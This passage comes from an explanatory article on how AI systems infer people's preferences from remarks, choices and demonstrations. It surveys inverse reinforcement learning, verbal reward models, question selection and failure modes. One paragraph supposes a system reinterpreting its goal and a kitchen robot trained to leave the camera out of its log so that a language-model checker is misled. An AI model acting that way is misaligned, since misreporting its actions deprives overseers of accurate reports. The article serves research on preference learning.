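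The same arithmetic works for the robot, using invented scores. The owner is cooking, and the robot offers to wait in the hallway or in the living room, where the family is sitting. Two hypotheses remain, each with probability 0.5. An owner who dislikes the camera would give the hallway a score of 4 and the living room 2. An owner who wants a clear floor would give the hallway 2 and the living room 3, because they carry dishes through the hallway. The owner picks the hallway.

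- Camera: exp(4) / (exp(4) + exp(2)) ≈ 0.88
- Clear floor: exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(3)) ≈ 0.27

Multiplying both by 0.5 and dividing by the sum gives new weights of about 0.77 and 0.23. These match the hallway example for inverse reinforcement learning because the gaps between the scores are the same, +2 and −1. The scores in that example came from a list of features and weights, whereas HyperTrace uses a language model to estimate them from a sentence.

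At the end of a conversation, the five hypotheses go into a long-term memory, labelled by topic. The next conversation begins with the five stored hypotheses closest to the user's opening message, and the model reuses or replaces each one. How much a conversation changes the stored weights depends on

α = (1 − exp(−T)) × √(1 − H)

where T is the number of turns that passed the filter and H measures how evenly the final weights are spread, from 0 (one hypothesis has everything) to 1 (all are equal). The new stored weight is (1 − α) times the old one plus α times the weight from this conversation. With one useful turn and final weights of 0.77 and 0.23, α is about 0.29. If the weights had stayed equal, α would be 0 and the memory would keep its old weights.

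The researchers measured how often each system could predict which reply a user would choose, once it had seen more than 20 turns. They sampled 50 users from PRISM, which contains the choices of real people from many countries, and 50 from PersonaMem-v2, which contains the choices of simulated people.

| Method | PRISM | PersonaMem-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| HyperTrace | 61.4% | 37.7% |
| A running summary of the user's preferences | 54.4% | 30.4% |
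| The last five turns as examples | 51.6% | 29.2% |
| Five hypotheses written afresh each time, without running weights | 49.6% | 29.0% |

HyperTrace leads by about seven points on both. It is less clear whether the weights are responsible. With five weighted hypotheses but no long-term memory, accuracy on PRISM was 54.9%, about the same as for the running summary. Without the filter, accuracy was 50.5%. No version removed only the weights. The method in the last row of the table comes closest, but it also differs from HyperTrace in other ways.

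The results also don't show that the weights are calibrated. GPT-5 gave similar scores when asked twice about the same case, but a model that was consistently overconfident would do the same. Shen and colleagues describe this as a check on consistency, not as evidence of calibration.

### When the evidence is a remark

HyperTrace learns from choices among replies. Shen and colleagues say it doesn't infer preferences directly from verbal critiques, so its results are only indirect evidence about learning from remarks.

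The reweighting step would have to change most. When a user picks from replies on the screen, the choice rule can compare the chosen reply with the others. A remark like "Can't you wait somewhere else?" doesn't come with a list of alternatives, so the program would have to generate other things the owner might have said, as in the flight experiment, or get a likelihood in some other way. But the revising step should get easier, since a remark often includes the speaker's reason.

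*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) includes such a step in a system that recommends investment portfolios. Each of its 200 hypotheses is a set of weights on dimensions such as risk tolerance. When the user writes a free-form statement, a language model scores it on every dimension, so "I love volatility" counts towards higher risk tolerance. A program then uses these scores to adjust how much weight each hypothesis gets, up to a limit. If the user mentions something that matches no dimension, the system can propose a new one.

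The limit keeps one misread remark from determining the conclusion. But the adjustment is only a stand-in for a likelihood, because nobody has measured how often investors with a given risk tolerance say they love volatility. The experiments also used simulated investors, so they can't show how well the scores fit how real people talk.

Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2024), in *MAPLE*, turn the question round. They ask the language model which preference weights are probable given the remark, and combine the answer with ordinary comparisons:

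P(ω | comparisons, remarks) ∝ P(comparisons | ω) × P(ω | remarks)

Here ω is a list of the weights a route-planning program gives to concepts such as safety, speed and scenery. A simulated driver might explain that they are taking the family to the countryside at the weekend and aren't in a hurry. The language model produces several estimates of the weights from this explanation, and a candidate ω becomes more probable the closer it is to them. Comparisons between routes then update these probabilities through the choice rule.

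This avoids calculating the probability of a sentence, but it mixes the model's prior assumptions about drivers with what this driver said, and the formula can't separate the two.

In the routing tests, the remarks set the relative importance of the concepts almost at once, and further comparisons hardly changed it. In a simulated household with five rounds of feedback, the small model Mistral-7B predicted 92% of new preferences correctly, compared with 83% for GPT-4o-mini and 82% for comparisons alone. Plans based on GPT-4o-mini's weights were also much worse than those based on comparisons, because it had badly misread some of the instructions. Using a remark can therefore give worse results than having no remark if the model misreads it.

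### Which question to ask next

The owner who chose the hallway has left the robot with weights of 0.77 and 0.23. Before it asks anything, it can work out how much each possible question would tell it. The standard measure is the *expected information gain*:

gain = H(answer) − Σ (weight of h) × H(answer | h)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. The first term is how unsure the robot is about what the owner will say, and the second is how unsure it would still be if it knew which hypothesis was true. The table gives invented probabilities for four questions.

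| Question | "Yes" if it's the camera | "Yes" if it's the floor | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| May I charge in the kitchen at midnight? | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| May I come into the kitchen while you cook? | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| May I charge in the living room while you read? | 5% | 95% | 0.54 |
| Shall I wait by the bookcase, not the window? | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Only the living-room question separates the two explanations. If the owner says no, the probability of the camera explanation rises to 98%, and if they say yes, the probability of the clear-floor explanation rises from 23% to 85%. The midnight question was useful while dirt was still a possible explanation but is useless now, so the best question depends on which explanations remain.

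The bookcase question shows why both terms are needed. The robot can't predict the owner's answer, but knowing the right explanation wouldn't help it do so. Choudhury and colleagues give a similar example from the game of 20 Questions, in which a player has to identify a famous person. The player may be very unsure whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal, but the answer would hardly help. The researchers have the language model propose a set of questions, calculate the gain for each and ask the best one. This raised the success rate by an average of 37 percentage points compared with prompting the model for its next question. It also improved film recommendations.

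Simple prompting still works to some extent. Li and colleagues tested an approach they call generative active task elicitation, or GATE. GPT-4 interviewed people for five minutes, either making up cases for them to judge, asking yes-or-no questions, or asking open questions. It then predicted each person's judgments on held-out cases. The 388 participants gave their own views on which articles they would read, which email addresses a website should accept, and when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread.

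In all three areas, the yes-or-no questions did better than a paragraph that participants had written about their preferences, although for stealing bread there were too few participants to rule out chance. Participants generally found an interview no more tiring than writing the paragraph, and often less. Unprompted descriptions can conflict with the writer's later judgments. For example, one participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one that ended in ".edu". CLIPR also questions the user, and likewise has the model choose what to ask without calculating a gain.

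Newer work tries to produce good questions with less computation or more variety. In *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025) use a model that simulates the answers a person might give later, instead of keeping a list of hypotheses. It asks the question that should most reduce the uncertainty about those answers. They tested this on 20 Questions, opinion polls and student assessments. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) trained a small language model to imitate the beliefs and questions of a program that approximates the Bayesian calculation. In a film-recommendation task, the model's pick moved from the middle of the user's ranking (0.50, where 0 is the top) to near the top (0.10).

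Tiwari and colleagues' system selects from several kinds of question, such as asking the person to pick between two portfolios or asking about a firm rule. They found that selecting by predicted reduction in uncertainty can keep favouring a kind of question for which the predicted reduction is large but the actual reduction rarely is. The system therefore also tracks how much recent questions actually reduced its uncertainty.

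The person also has to be able to answer the question. In the routing experiment by Mahmud and colleagues, the simulated driver couldn't choose between two routes that were too similar on the concepts that mattered most. About 64% of random pairs were answerable, but only 43% of the pairs the program picked as most informative. The program scores each pair by how close a call it is under each candidate list of weights, so it tends to pick pairs that are too close for the driver to answer. When a language model screened the pairs, using the driver's earlier comments on which ones were too hard, the answerable share rose to 58%.

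### Letting the conversation serve as the reward

All of these systems turn what the person says into weights of some kind. A *verbal reward model* is a language model that is instead given the person's own words each time it judges a new action. Its uncertainty shows only in its confidence in each verdict, rather than being spread over a list of explanations.

*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced the basic design with GPT-3. The prompt contains a description of the task, a few examples that the user has judged and explained, the agent's latest behaviour, and the question of whether that behaviour meets the user's objective. A program turns the model's "yes" or "no" into a reward of 1 or 0, and an agent trains on these rewards.

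In one test, the agent had to accept or refuse a share of a sum of money on behalf of someone who would refuse, say, anything under 30%. Given one labelled example with a short explanation, the language model labelled new offers accurately. Without the explanation, accuracy fell by about 32% on average. In a harder negotiation game, the model did as well with three explained examples as an ordinary classifier did with hundreds of labelled ones.

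The researchers had defined most of the objectives, but in a small pilot ten people chose their own negotiating style, such as "polite" or "stubborn", and explained three examples of it. They later rated the resulting agent 3.7 out of 5 for how well it matched that style, compared with 1.6 for an agent trained on the opposite answers.

Blair and colleagues added a conversation to this design and called the result Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment. In their first study, on apple picking, the grid has four orchards, one of which belongs to the agent. The system groups similar trajectories and shows the most typical one from each group, and the person says in one to three sentences whether the agent was respectful and why.

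A language model reads these critiques alongside the trajectories, which a program has written out as grids of letters. It then tells the person which criteria they seem to be using. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), a fuller account of the same system, gives an example in which the model suggests that the key factor seems to be whether the agent stays in its own orchard. The model then asks whether the person would also consider picking up rubbish or stealing apples. The person replies, and can judge the first trajectories again.

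Next, the verbal reward model judges a separate pool of trajectories, and the system asks about the one with the highest uncertainty:

U = 1 − |p(respectful) − p(disrespectful)|

This measure is cruder than expected information gain. Applied to the robot's four questions, it ranks the useless bookcase question first, with U = 1, and gives the living-room question only 0.52. This flaw matters less here than it would with only yes-or-no answers, because the person also explains their verdict, and the explanation can be informative even when the verdict isn't.

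For its final judgments, the model receives the whole conversation and a new trajectory, and returns 1 if "respectful" is the more probable label. It can account for conditions that depend on more than one moment, such as whether the agent cleared the rubbish before taking an apple.

The second study used dilemmas in which a driverless car has to hit one group or another. In both studies, each participant also labelled 50 cases. The researchers tested the systems on 20 of these and used the other 30 to train small neural networks for comparison.

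| | "Respectful" apple picking | Driving dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 9 |
| Agreement between participants (kappa) | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Verbal reward model, full conversation | 68% | 65% |
| Verbal reward model, critiques only | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on the person's own 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

Each apple-picking score averages the accuracy on respectful cases and the accuracy on disrespectful cases, so guessing gives 50%. Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. The participants used 12 different features to judge respect. One person cared only about whether the agent stayed in its orchard, three people used seven features each, and only one pair of participants used the same set. Because their criteria differed so much, pooling everyone's labels was no better than guessing.

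Giving the model the full conversation instead of only the critiques improved accuracy by 9 points in the first study and 12 in the second. The second study had only nine participants, so its gain is uncertain, with a plausible range of 4 to 27 points. Blair and colleagues attribute the gains to reflection, but some of the gains may come from the extra information, since the model with only the critiques saw less of what the person had said. Several participants also said that the model's suggestions had changed their definition of respect.

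In the driving study, the simple network did clearly better than the conversation. It received each dilemma as 26 numbers that the researchers had chosen, such as the difference in how many people were on each side. A network given pictures instead reached only 67%, so prepared features help a lot when someone knows which ones matter. In apple picking, where the network received only a map of the grid, the conversation did better with four judged examples than the network did with 30.

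The conversations used fewer examples than labelling but took participants longer. The driving conversation took 18 minutes on average. Labelling all 50 dilemmas took 12 minutes, so the 30 labels the network needed would have taken about seven. For apple picking, the conversation took 16 minutes, and 30 labels took about eight.

According to the 2025 paper, the system ran on GPT-3.5, but Blair and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 Turbo wrote the suggestions. Both models are several generations old, so the 65% score on the driving dilemmas is a poor guide to how a current model would do with the same conversations. Participants disagreed about what counts as respectful, so even a better model would still have to learn each person's definition separately.

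## How the method differs from inverse reinforcement learning

HyperTrace puts a language model's scores into the exponential choice rule from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), so the two approaches can use the same arithmetic. They differ in the evidence they start from and in what they must assume about people.

### The two methods step by step

Suppose the kitchen robot has to learn where to charge. With IRL, it watches where its owner plugs it in, whereas with inference from remarks, it plugs itself in somewhere and learns from the owner's comment.

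| | IRL | Inference from remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | What a person does | What a person says about an action |
| Whose action | The person's own | The agent's |
| Human model | An equation, such as the exponential choice rule | Mostly what a language model absorbed from text |
| Output | Weights, or a network that returns a number | Labels, written rules or weighted hypotheses |
| Data about the task or person | From a few demonstrations to thousands | Often ten or so responses |
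| What researchers can prove | How some errors in the equation affect the reward | Very little so far |

With inverse reinforcement learning, the robot learns only about situations the owner gets into, and it treats the owner's mistakes as evidence of what the owner values. An owner who is asleep at midnight never demonstrates where to charge at that hour. A robot that acts for itself can try charging in the kitchen and see what the owner says. The owner only has to recognise a bad choice, which is easier than making a good one. The drawback is that someone has to put up with the robot's bad choices, or at least with hearing them proposed.

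The difference in data is smaller than it appears, because the language model was already trained on a vast amount of text about people. If this owner's values are unusual, ten remarks may not outweigh what the model learned from that text.

### Why behaviour alone does not fix values

Any record of behaviour fits many reward functions. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change any choice. Observing the person in more situations can resolve some of the rest, but *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a kind of ambiguity that no amount of observation can resolve.

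A person can be modeled as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward into actions and includes the person's skill, habits and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions, such as a robot's owner always plugging it into a hallway outlet while cooking.

| Explanation | Reward for kitchen | Reward for hallway | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes the robot's company | −2 | 0 | Picks the best option |
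| Loves the robot's company | +2 | 0 | Picks the worst option |
| Cares about nothing | 0 | 0 | Picks the hallway whatever the reward |
| Wants to do exactly what they do | 0 | 1 | Picks the best option |

All four owners use the hallway. A longer record of behavior doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, and explanations of all four kinds still fit.

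The exponential choice rule has the same gap because it depends on β × R, which stays the same if both numbers change sign. The owner picks the hallway 88% of the time whether β is 1 and the kitchen's reward is −2, or β is −1 and the reward is +2. IRL gets the sensible answer only because researchers assume that β is positive.

Choosing the simplest explanation would favour explanations nobody believes. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. A programmer can turn the first explanation into the second by adding two minus signs, so their programs are about equally long. Either of the last two explanations can be built from the record of behaviour with a few extra lines, but a realistic account of a human needs a longer program because it has to describe how people go wrong. For example, irrelevant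 numbers such as the last digits of their social security number affect what people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The paper proves the part about minus signs, assuming a reasonable programming language. It also argues that the realistic explanation is longer, but labels that claim a conjecture. The proof is enough to show that simplicity doesn't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

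If an agent assumes nothing about the planner, then whatever it does, some reward function fits all the evidence and makes its loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss. To do better, it needs assumptions about what people want or how rational they are that it can't get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. People evidently make such assumptions, since they judge each other's motives all the time and often agree.

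### Can a language model supply the missing assumptions?

Stuart Russell, who helped introduce IRL, questioned whether the result matters in practice. He pointed to a chess game that Garry Kasparov won against the computer Deep Blue in 1997. It would be ridiculous to conclude that Kasparov had tried to lose and failed.

Armstrong agreed about that game. But when he tried to lose at chess to his young daughter, he sometimes failed because she didn't see the trick he had left for her. A public win by Kasparov with $700,000 at stake shows that he wanted to win, but a win against his small daughter for 700,000 Monopoly dollars might not. Both kinds of dollar are coloured paper, so an observer must already know why one kind matters more.

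In 2023 Armstrong argued that language models do have this knowledge, because people's writing is full of assumptions about what other people want. When he described both games to a version of GPT-3, it answered that Kasparov definitely wanted to win the public match, but probably cared more about encouraging his daughter when he played her. Armstrong concluded, with some reservations, that language models get round the problem. The theorem still holds, but the model supplies the necessary assumptions.

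These examples are rather easy, because almost any reader would give the same answers. They show that a language model has absorbed common assumptions about people, which rule out an owner who always picks the worst option. The model could still have the wrong assumptions about a particular owner.

The assumptions also depend on how a company trains its model. In one test, the original GPT-3, which had not been trained on human feedback, gave a wide range of creative but unhelpful answers to the same questions. Whoever chooses the people who give that feedback has some influence over which motives the model treats as plausible.

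One of Armstrong's reservations is that a system may write well about "human flourishing" without having our concept of it. The usual reply is that text reflects the world. People write "dogs are mammals" more often than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals, so a capable model should learn the right concepts. This is convincing for dogs and kitchens but less so for flourishing, which people understand in different ways and have never had to define for situations that don't exist yet.

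Another worry is that a system given a goal in words, such as "ensure human flourishing", could make the goal much easier to achieve by reinterpreting the words. Defenders answer that this can happen only if the same system also controls the interpretation, and that a separate language model has no incentive to distort the meaning. But the first system can still mislead the second. If a language model checks the kitchen robot's written log to see whether the robot respected its owner's privacy, training may favour a robot that leaves the camera out of the log.

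A third objection is that text is a poor source for learning to infer people's goals from their actions. Writers seldom spell out this inference, and they often get it wrong because goals are hard to put into words. Descriptions of what people do are easier to write and more common. It may be better to ask the model what a person with a given goal would do, then use Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the action. HyperTrace does something close to this when it scores each reply for a given kind of user. Several goals can still predict the same action, but the program can keep them all as candidates.

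### Speaking is also behaviour

The same argument applies even to a direct remark such as "I dislike the camera", because speaking is also an action. An owner who dislikes the camera and says what they mean produces the same sentences as one who loves it and always says the opposite of what they mean. Asking "Do you mean that?" doesn't help, because both would say yes.

Inference from remarks therefore also rests on a normative assumption, that people mostly mean what they say. This is often safer than the assumption behind IRL, because it requires people to know what they want and have no reason to hide it, but not to be any good at getting it. For example, the players discussed later in this section crash a simulated spacecraft because they misjudge gravity. Their flying is misleading evidence about where they wanted to land, but any of them could have pointed to the landing pad.

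A person's statements can also be insincere, as in an example from Armstrong and Mindermann. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She might want his money and trust the odds, or she might want to charm him by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he will. Her reward for winning the hand in the first case is the exact negative of her reward in the second. If she now says "I'm going to take all your money", her statement hardly helps distinguish the two motives, because she might say that at a poker table with either one.

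Remarks and actions tend to mislead in different ways. Politeness, for example, affects what people say more than what they do. If an owner says a robot is no trouble but carries it out of the kitchen every evening, the assumption linking remarks to values or the one linking actions to values must be wrong for this owner, so the robot has a reason to ask.

### What happens when the human model is wrong

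Researchers call a human model *misspecified* when it differs from how people behave, as every human model does to some extent. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found in simulations that misunderstanding irrational behaviour did much more harm than the behaviour itself. One simulated person is short-sighted and heads for a small reward nearby because a larger one is too many steps away for them to consider. A learner that uses the exponential choice rule concludes that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one.

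Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the standard human models tolerate.

- The assumption that people always act optimally tolerates no error at all.
- The exponential rule still leads to the right best course of action if, in every situation, the person takes the best action more often than any other. To recover how the person ranks all courses of action, the rule has to be exactly right except for β.

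The effect of a wrong β depends on the amount of data, which explains the apparent conflict between the exception for β and the earlier finding that overestimating β is particularly harmful. Skalse and Abate assume unlimited observations, in which case a wrong β only multiplies every reward by the same number. When the robot has seen only one choice, β determines how much to conclude from it.

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong *discount rate*, the factor by which a reward counts for less with each step of delay. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all courses of action the same way. They show that a mistake in the discount rate, however small, can produce an error of at least 0.5 in the inferred reward,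 which leaves it largely unrelated to the true reward. The same is true if the learner is slightly wrong about how actions affect the world.

A small error in the assumed discount rate can have a large effect. Suppose a reward function gives the robot +900 for entering the hallway and −1,000 for leaving it one step later. At a discount rate of 0.90, the −1,000 is worth −900 on entry, so the two amounts cancel and don't affect any choice. A learner that assumes 0.90 therefore can't determine whether they are part of the reward. If the true rate is 0.91, the −1,000 is worth −910 on entry, and each trip through the hallway has a net reward of −10. That would outweigh the owner's real preferences, which are worth 2 or 3 points.

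Few people would expect a real owner to have such a reward, and a well-designed program would avoid inferring one. Skalse and Abate say that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid the problem, as long as the true one isn't ruled out too.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also prove that an arbitrarily small error in the human model can lead to a very large error in the reward, but their proof uses a person whose behaviour differs from the model at exactly the actions in the data. Under a further condition, they show that

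expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2 / c) × D

D is the average gap between the probabilities the human model gives to actions and the person's real probabilities of taking them, in the situations the person encounters. c measures how quickly the fit gets worse as the weights move away from their best values. Halving D halves the upper limit on the error, so improving the human model is worthwhile.

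The condition is roughly that raising the reward for something never makes it less attractive. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found that the condition fails even in a simple navigation problem.

The researchers also tested the idea on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Ten people played, and many crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The program had to infer the pad's position from a policy trained to imitate these players. It started with a model of a human player who flew almost perfectly. As the researchers made the model more like the real players, the error in the inferred position fell.

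Skalse and Abate object that the distance between two lists of weights is a poor measure of error. Doubling every weight gives a list that is far from the original but leads to the same actions, while a list of tiny weights is very close to its own negative, which leads to the opposite actions. They also point out that the proof assumes a single best-fitting reward, which is rarely true in practice.

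The two sets of results are compatible, because one concerns the worst case over all reward functions and the other an average under favourable conditions. The experiments were fairly easy, though, because the unknown reward was always a single number, and cases like the hallway example were unlikely to arise. For a household robot with many features, the worst case deserves more weight.

### The same question for a language model

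Skalse and Abate treat a human model as a function that takes a reward and returns behaviour, and they work out which rewards lead to the same behaviour. This analysis is hard to repeat when the human model is inside a language model. A program can query the language model, one case at a time, for the probability that an owner who dislikes the camera would say "Can't you wait somewhere else?", but no one can write the outputs as an equation and solve it.

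Choudhury and colleagues found inconsistent probabilities, so there may not be a single function to analyse. Systems that infer a label or a rule directly from a remark, like the gridworld system, never calculate how likely the remark was.

Part of Hong and colleagues' approach could still be useful, because researchers can estimate something like D by assigning people preferences, recording what they say, and checking how much probability the language model gave to those remarks. But c has no obvious equivalent when the hypotheses are sentences, because a sentence has no weights to vary. Better predictions of what people say would therefore be encouraging, but researchers couldn't use them to put a limit on the error in the inferred values.

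Language models may be no more robust than the choice rule, even though no such theorems exist for them. A model that slightly misjudges how polite people are might infer something quite wrong about what they want, and for now only experiments can show how often this happens.

### Learning the inference from examples

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, avoid writing down a human model by collecting many examples of behaviour for which the reward is already known. They then train a neural network to predict the reward from the behaviour, by making this error as small as possible on average:

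( g(s, f(τ₁, …, τ_N)) − r(s) )²

Here f takes N trajectories and summarises what the person seems to want, g uses the summary to predict the reward of a situation s, and r(s) is the true reward. The situations with known rewards don't have to be ones the person visited.

Suppose a hundred people each get a card that lists how much each socket is worth to them, and then plug in the robot. A network trained on the cards and the choices can learn how people's choices relate to their values, which behaviour alone leaves uncertain. If people tend to overlook the socket behind the door, the network can learn that ignoring it doesn't show dislike. If they all picked the worst socket, it would learn to infer that the chosen socket is the one they value least.

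Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the predictions become as good as the behaviour allows, however irrational the people are. In their experiments, the method came close to the maximum score on an existing test with irrational behaviour. On simulated robot-arm tasks, it inferred rewards from very poor demonstrations as accurately as they allowed.

The proof requires new users to behave like the people in the dataset, which is hard to ensure. The neural network in the shape game, an early version of the same idea, probably had this problem with its live teachers. Researchers also can't assign someone's real views on privacy the way they can assign the value of a socket by handing out cards.

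### Combining behaviour with language

Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, use remarks on a robot's own actions but keep the choice rule. The user watches one trajectory and asks for a change, such as "Move farther from the stove". Two networks turn the trajectory and the remark into lists of numbers, φ and ψ, and their sum φ + ψ stands for an imaginary trajectory with the change made. A reward network then learns from two comparisons:

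1. The changed trajectory is better than the original, because the user asked for the change.
2. It is also better than trajectories with other changes, because the user could have asked for those and didn't.

The second comparison is a simple pragmatic inference, like the one in the flight experiment. It assumes that people ask for the most valuable change first, which isn't true of someone who mentions whatever they noticed last.

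In a study with people and a real robot, the method got ratings 23.9% higher on average than learning from choices between two trajectories, and was 11.3% more time-efficient. The time result partly addresses a concern from the gridworld study, that counting rounds of feedback makes comments look better than they are. But the networks first need many pairs of trajectories, each with a description of how the two differ. In simulation, the researchers produced these from a list of features, with over 600 sentences for each robot.

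In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), the person demonstrates the task and also gives an instruction. A robot arm carries a coffee mug past a person and a laptop, and 19 numbers describe the scene. A demonstration alone doesn't show whether the path curves to avoid the laptop or to stay near the person. GPT-4o reads the instruction and marks which of the 19 numbers matter. Training then adds random noise to the others and penalises the reward model if its output changes.

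This penalty works better than deleting the numbers marked irrelevant, because GPT-4o sometimes marks a number wrongly. The reward model can't use a deleted number, but with a penalty, the demonstrations can still outweigh a wrong mark. Compared with a method that only feeds the instruction to the reward model, Masked IRL performed up to 15% better and needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations.

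Instructions can be vague too. If the instruction is "Stay away", GPT-5 is given the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points, and infers what the person was avoiding. In a test on six simple preferences, its answers included the right one 76.4% of the time. The researchers then trained the reward model on the most accurate of five attempts, which makes the later results look somewhat better than a user should expect. In a test with clear instructions and 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot arm, Hwang and colleagues' method selected trajectories that fell short of the best available by 44.8% less than the simpler method's did.

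A language model can also be used for IRL without any verbal feedback. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model demonstrations and has it write the reward function as a short computer program.

1. The language model writes several candidate programs from expert trajectories and random ones.
2. Each candidate gets a score for how well it gives high rewards to the expert's situations and low rewards to the rest.
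3. The model sees the situations that a candidate got wrong and rewrites the code.
4. If necessary, an agent trains on the best program, and its trajectories become new examples of what not to reward.

On a set of grid puzzles, agents trained on one such program succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for agents trained on the true reward. GAIL, an established imitation method, reached 31% with 2,000 expert trajectories per puzzle, while GRACE used eight. On a simulated humanoid body, GAIL did better than GRACE, using 200 trajectories. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model struggled with the long lists of numbers describing the body's position.

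A programmer can read the resulting code, which is an advantage over a neural network. But GRACE keeps the main assumption of IRL, since its score treats the expert's situations as good. In the grid puzzles, the expert was a program that solves them perfectly. If the expert were a human who makes systematic mistakes, the language model might write readable code for the wrong reward, unless it filtered out the mistakes in an optional step that removes irrelevant situations.

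In *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) propose adding examples of bad behaviour so that a system can learn both a reward and safety rules expressed in words. So far they have tried this only in a small text-based navigation task.

### When to use which

IRL is the better choice for things people do well but struggle to describe. Few drivers could say how much room they leave a cyclist on a wet road, but a few weeks of driving data would show it. IRL also makes sense when recordings already exist, or when designers need a human model they can write down and analyse. It works poorly when people make systematic mistakes that nobody has modelled.

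Remarks are more useful than observed behavior when the person can judge a result but can't produce it, or never encounters the situation that matters. They also help when the person's reason affects what the agent should do next, or when no one has listed the important feature in advance, as with the robot's camera. They are less useful from people who have something to gain by misleading the agent, such as a customer haggling over a price, whose past purchases are probably better evidence.

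Supervised reward inference needs a large group of people with known goals who behave like the eventual users. This is realistic for a company that sells robot arms to warehouses, but much less realistic for anyone trying to learn a person's moral views.

When a person can both demonstrate a task and describe what they want, it helps to ask for both. "Stay away from the laptop" identifies the relevant feature but not the distance to keep, and a single demonstration that passes 30 centimetres from the laptop gives the robot a fair idea of that distance.

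## How the inference goes wrong, and how the errors show

Asking for both a demonstration and a description removes some ambiguity, but a system can still misread what it gets. The table gives one example each of seven errors. In every row, the person's remark is ordinary, and a sensible reader might draw the same wrong conclusion from the record alone.

| Error | What the agent did | What the person said | Wrong conclusion |
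|---|---|---|---|
| The remark is about something the model can't see | Parked by the sofa, on a toy its camera missed | "Not there!" | Keep away from the sofa |
| The blame falls on the wrong feature | Charged in the kitchen with its fan running | "Do you have to?" | Keep out of the kitchen (it was the fan) |
| The conclusion reaches too far | Put a joke in an email to the user's boss | "No jokes, please." | No jokes in birthday cards either |
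| The model fills a gap with what is typical | Suggested a sewing course to a man | "Great, I love designing clothes." | The user is a woman, with a typical woman's tastes |
| The model takes the words at face value | Vacuumed during a phone call | "No, no, it's fine." | Vacuuming during calls is welcome |
| The question changes the answer | Asked, "You don't mind if I charge here, do you?" | "I suppose not." | The owner is happy with this |
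| The person has changed | Ordered oat milk, as it has all year | "I've gone back to cow's milk." | Oat milk, because fifty earlier remarks favour it |

### Things the model can't see

The language model works from a record of the action, which may leave out things the person can see in the room. If the record leaves out the toy, the model has to connect "Not there!" to something else, and the sofa is the obvious candidate. The hidden grey path in the gridworld study caused the same problem, and the instructions on phrasing reduced it.

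One sign of this error is that a person gives opposite verdicts on actions whose records look the same. Suppose the robot parks by the sofa on Monday without complaint, but its owner shouts at it for parking there on Tuesday. If the two records match in every feature, either the owner's mood has changed or something important is missing from the record. Another warning sign is that several models interpret the same remark differently.

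The best remedy is a fuller record, such as a photograph of the room or the previous few trajectories. It also helps if the output format lets the model answer that it can't tell what the remark refers to, because a model that has to label every remark will mislabel the ones it lacks the information to interpret.

### Features that change together

Suppose the robot charges only in the kitchen, and its fan runs whenever it charges. The owner's complaints suggest that the combination is worth −3. If the system starts with equal uncertainty about the kitchen and the fan, it will assign −1.5 to each. A hundred more complaints will make it almost certain that the two weights add up to −3, but they won't change the split. The system would learn more about the split from the owner's reaction to one night of charging in the hallway with the fan on.

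A designer can detect the problem by removing one feature from the inferred rule and checking whether the rule still fits the record. If "keep out of the kitchen" and "don't run the fan near people" fit equally well, the evidence doesn't show which one the person meant. The designer can then change one thing at a time, or ask the person for their reason. In the QuickLAP driving experiment, for example, the driver's words revealed whether they minded the cone or the puddle, which the swerve alone didn't show.

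### Conclusions that reach too far, or not far enough

A person who objects to emojis in emails to their boss may like them everywhere else. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) collected 100 pieces of feedback that, like this one, were meant only for some situations. They measured how far a model's answers moved towards the feedback where it applied (ideally 1) and how much they changed where it didn't (ideally 0). Putting the feedback in the prompt of Mistral 7B, a small model of the time, gave 0.68 where it applied and 0.50 where it didn't. When the model first had to reason about whether the feedback applied, the unwanted change fell to 0.25, but the wanted change also fell, to 0.40.

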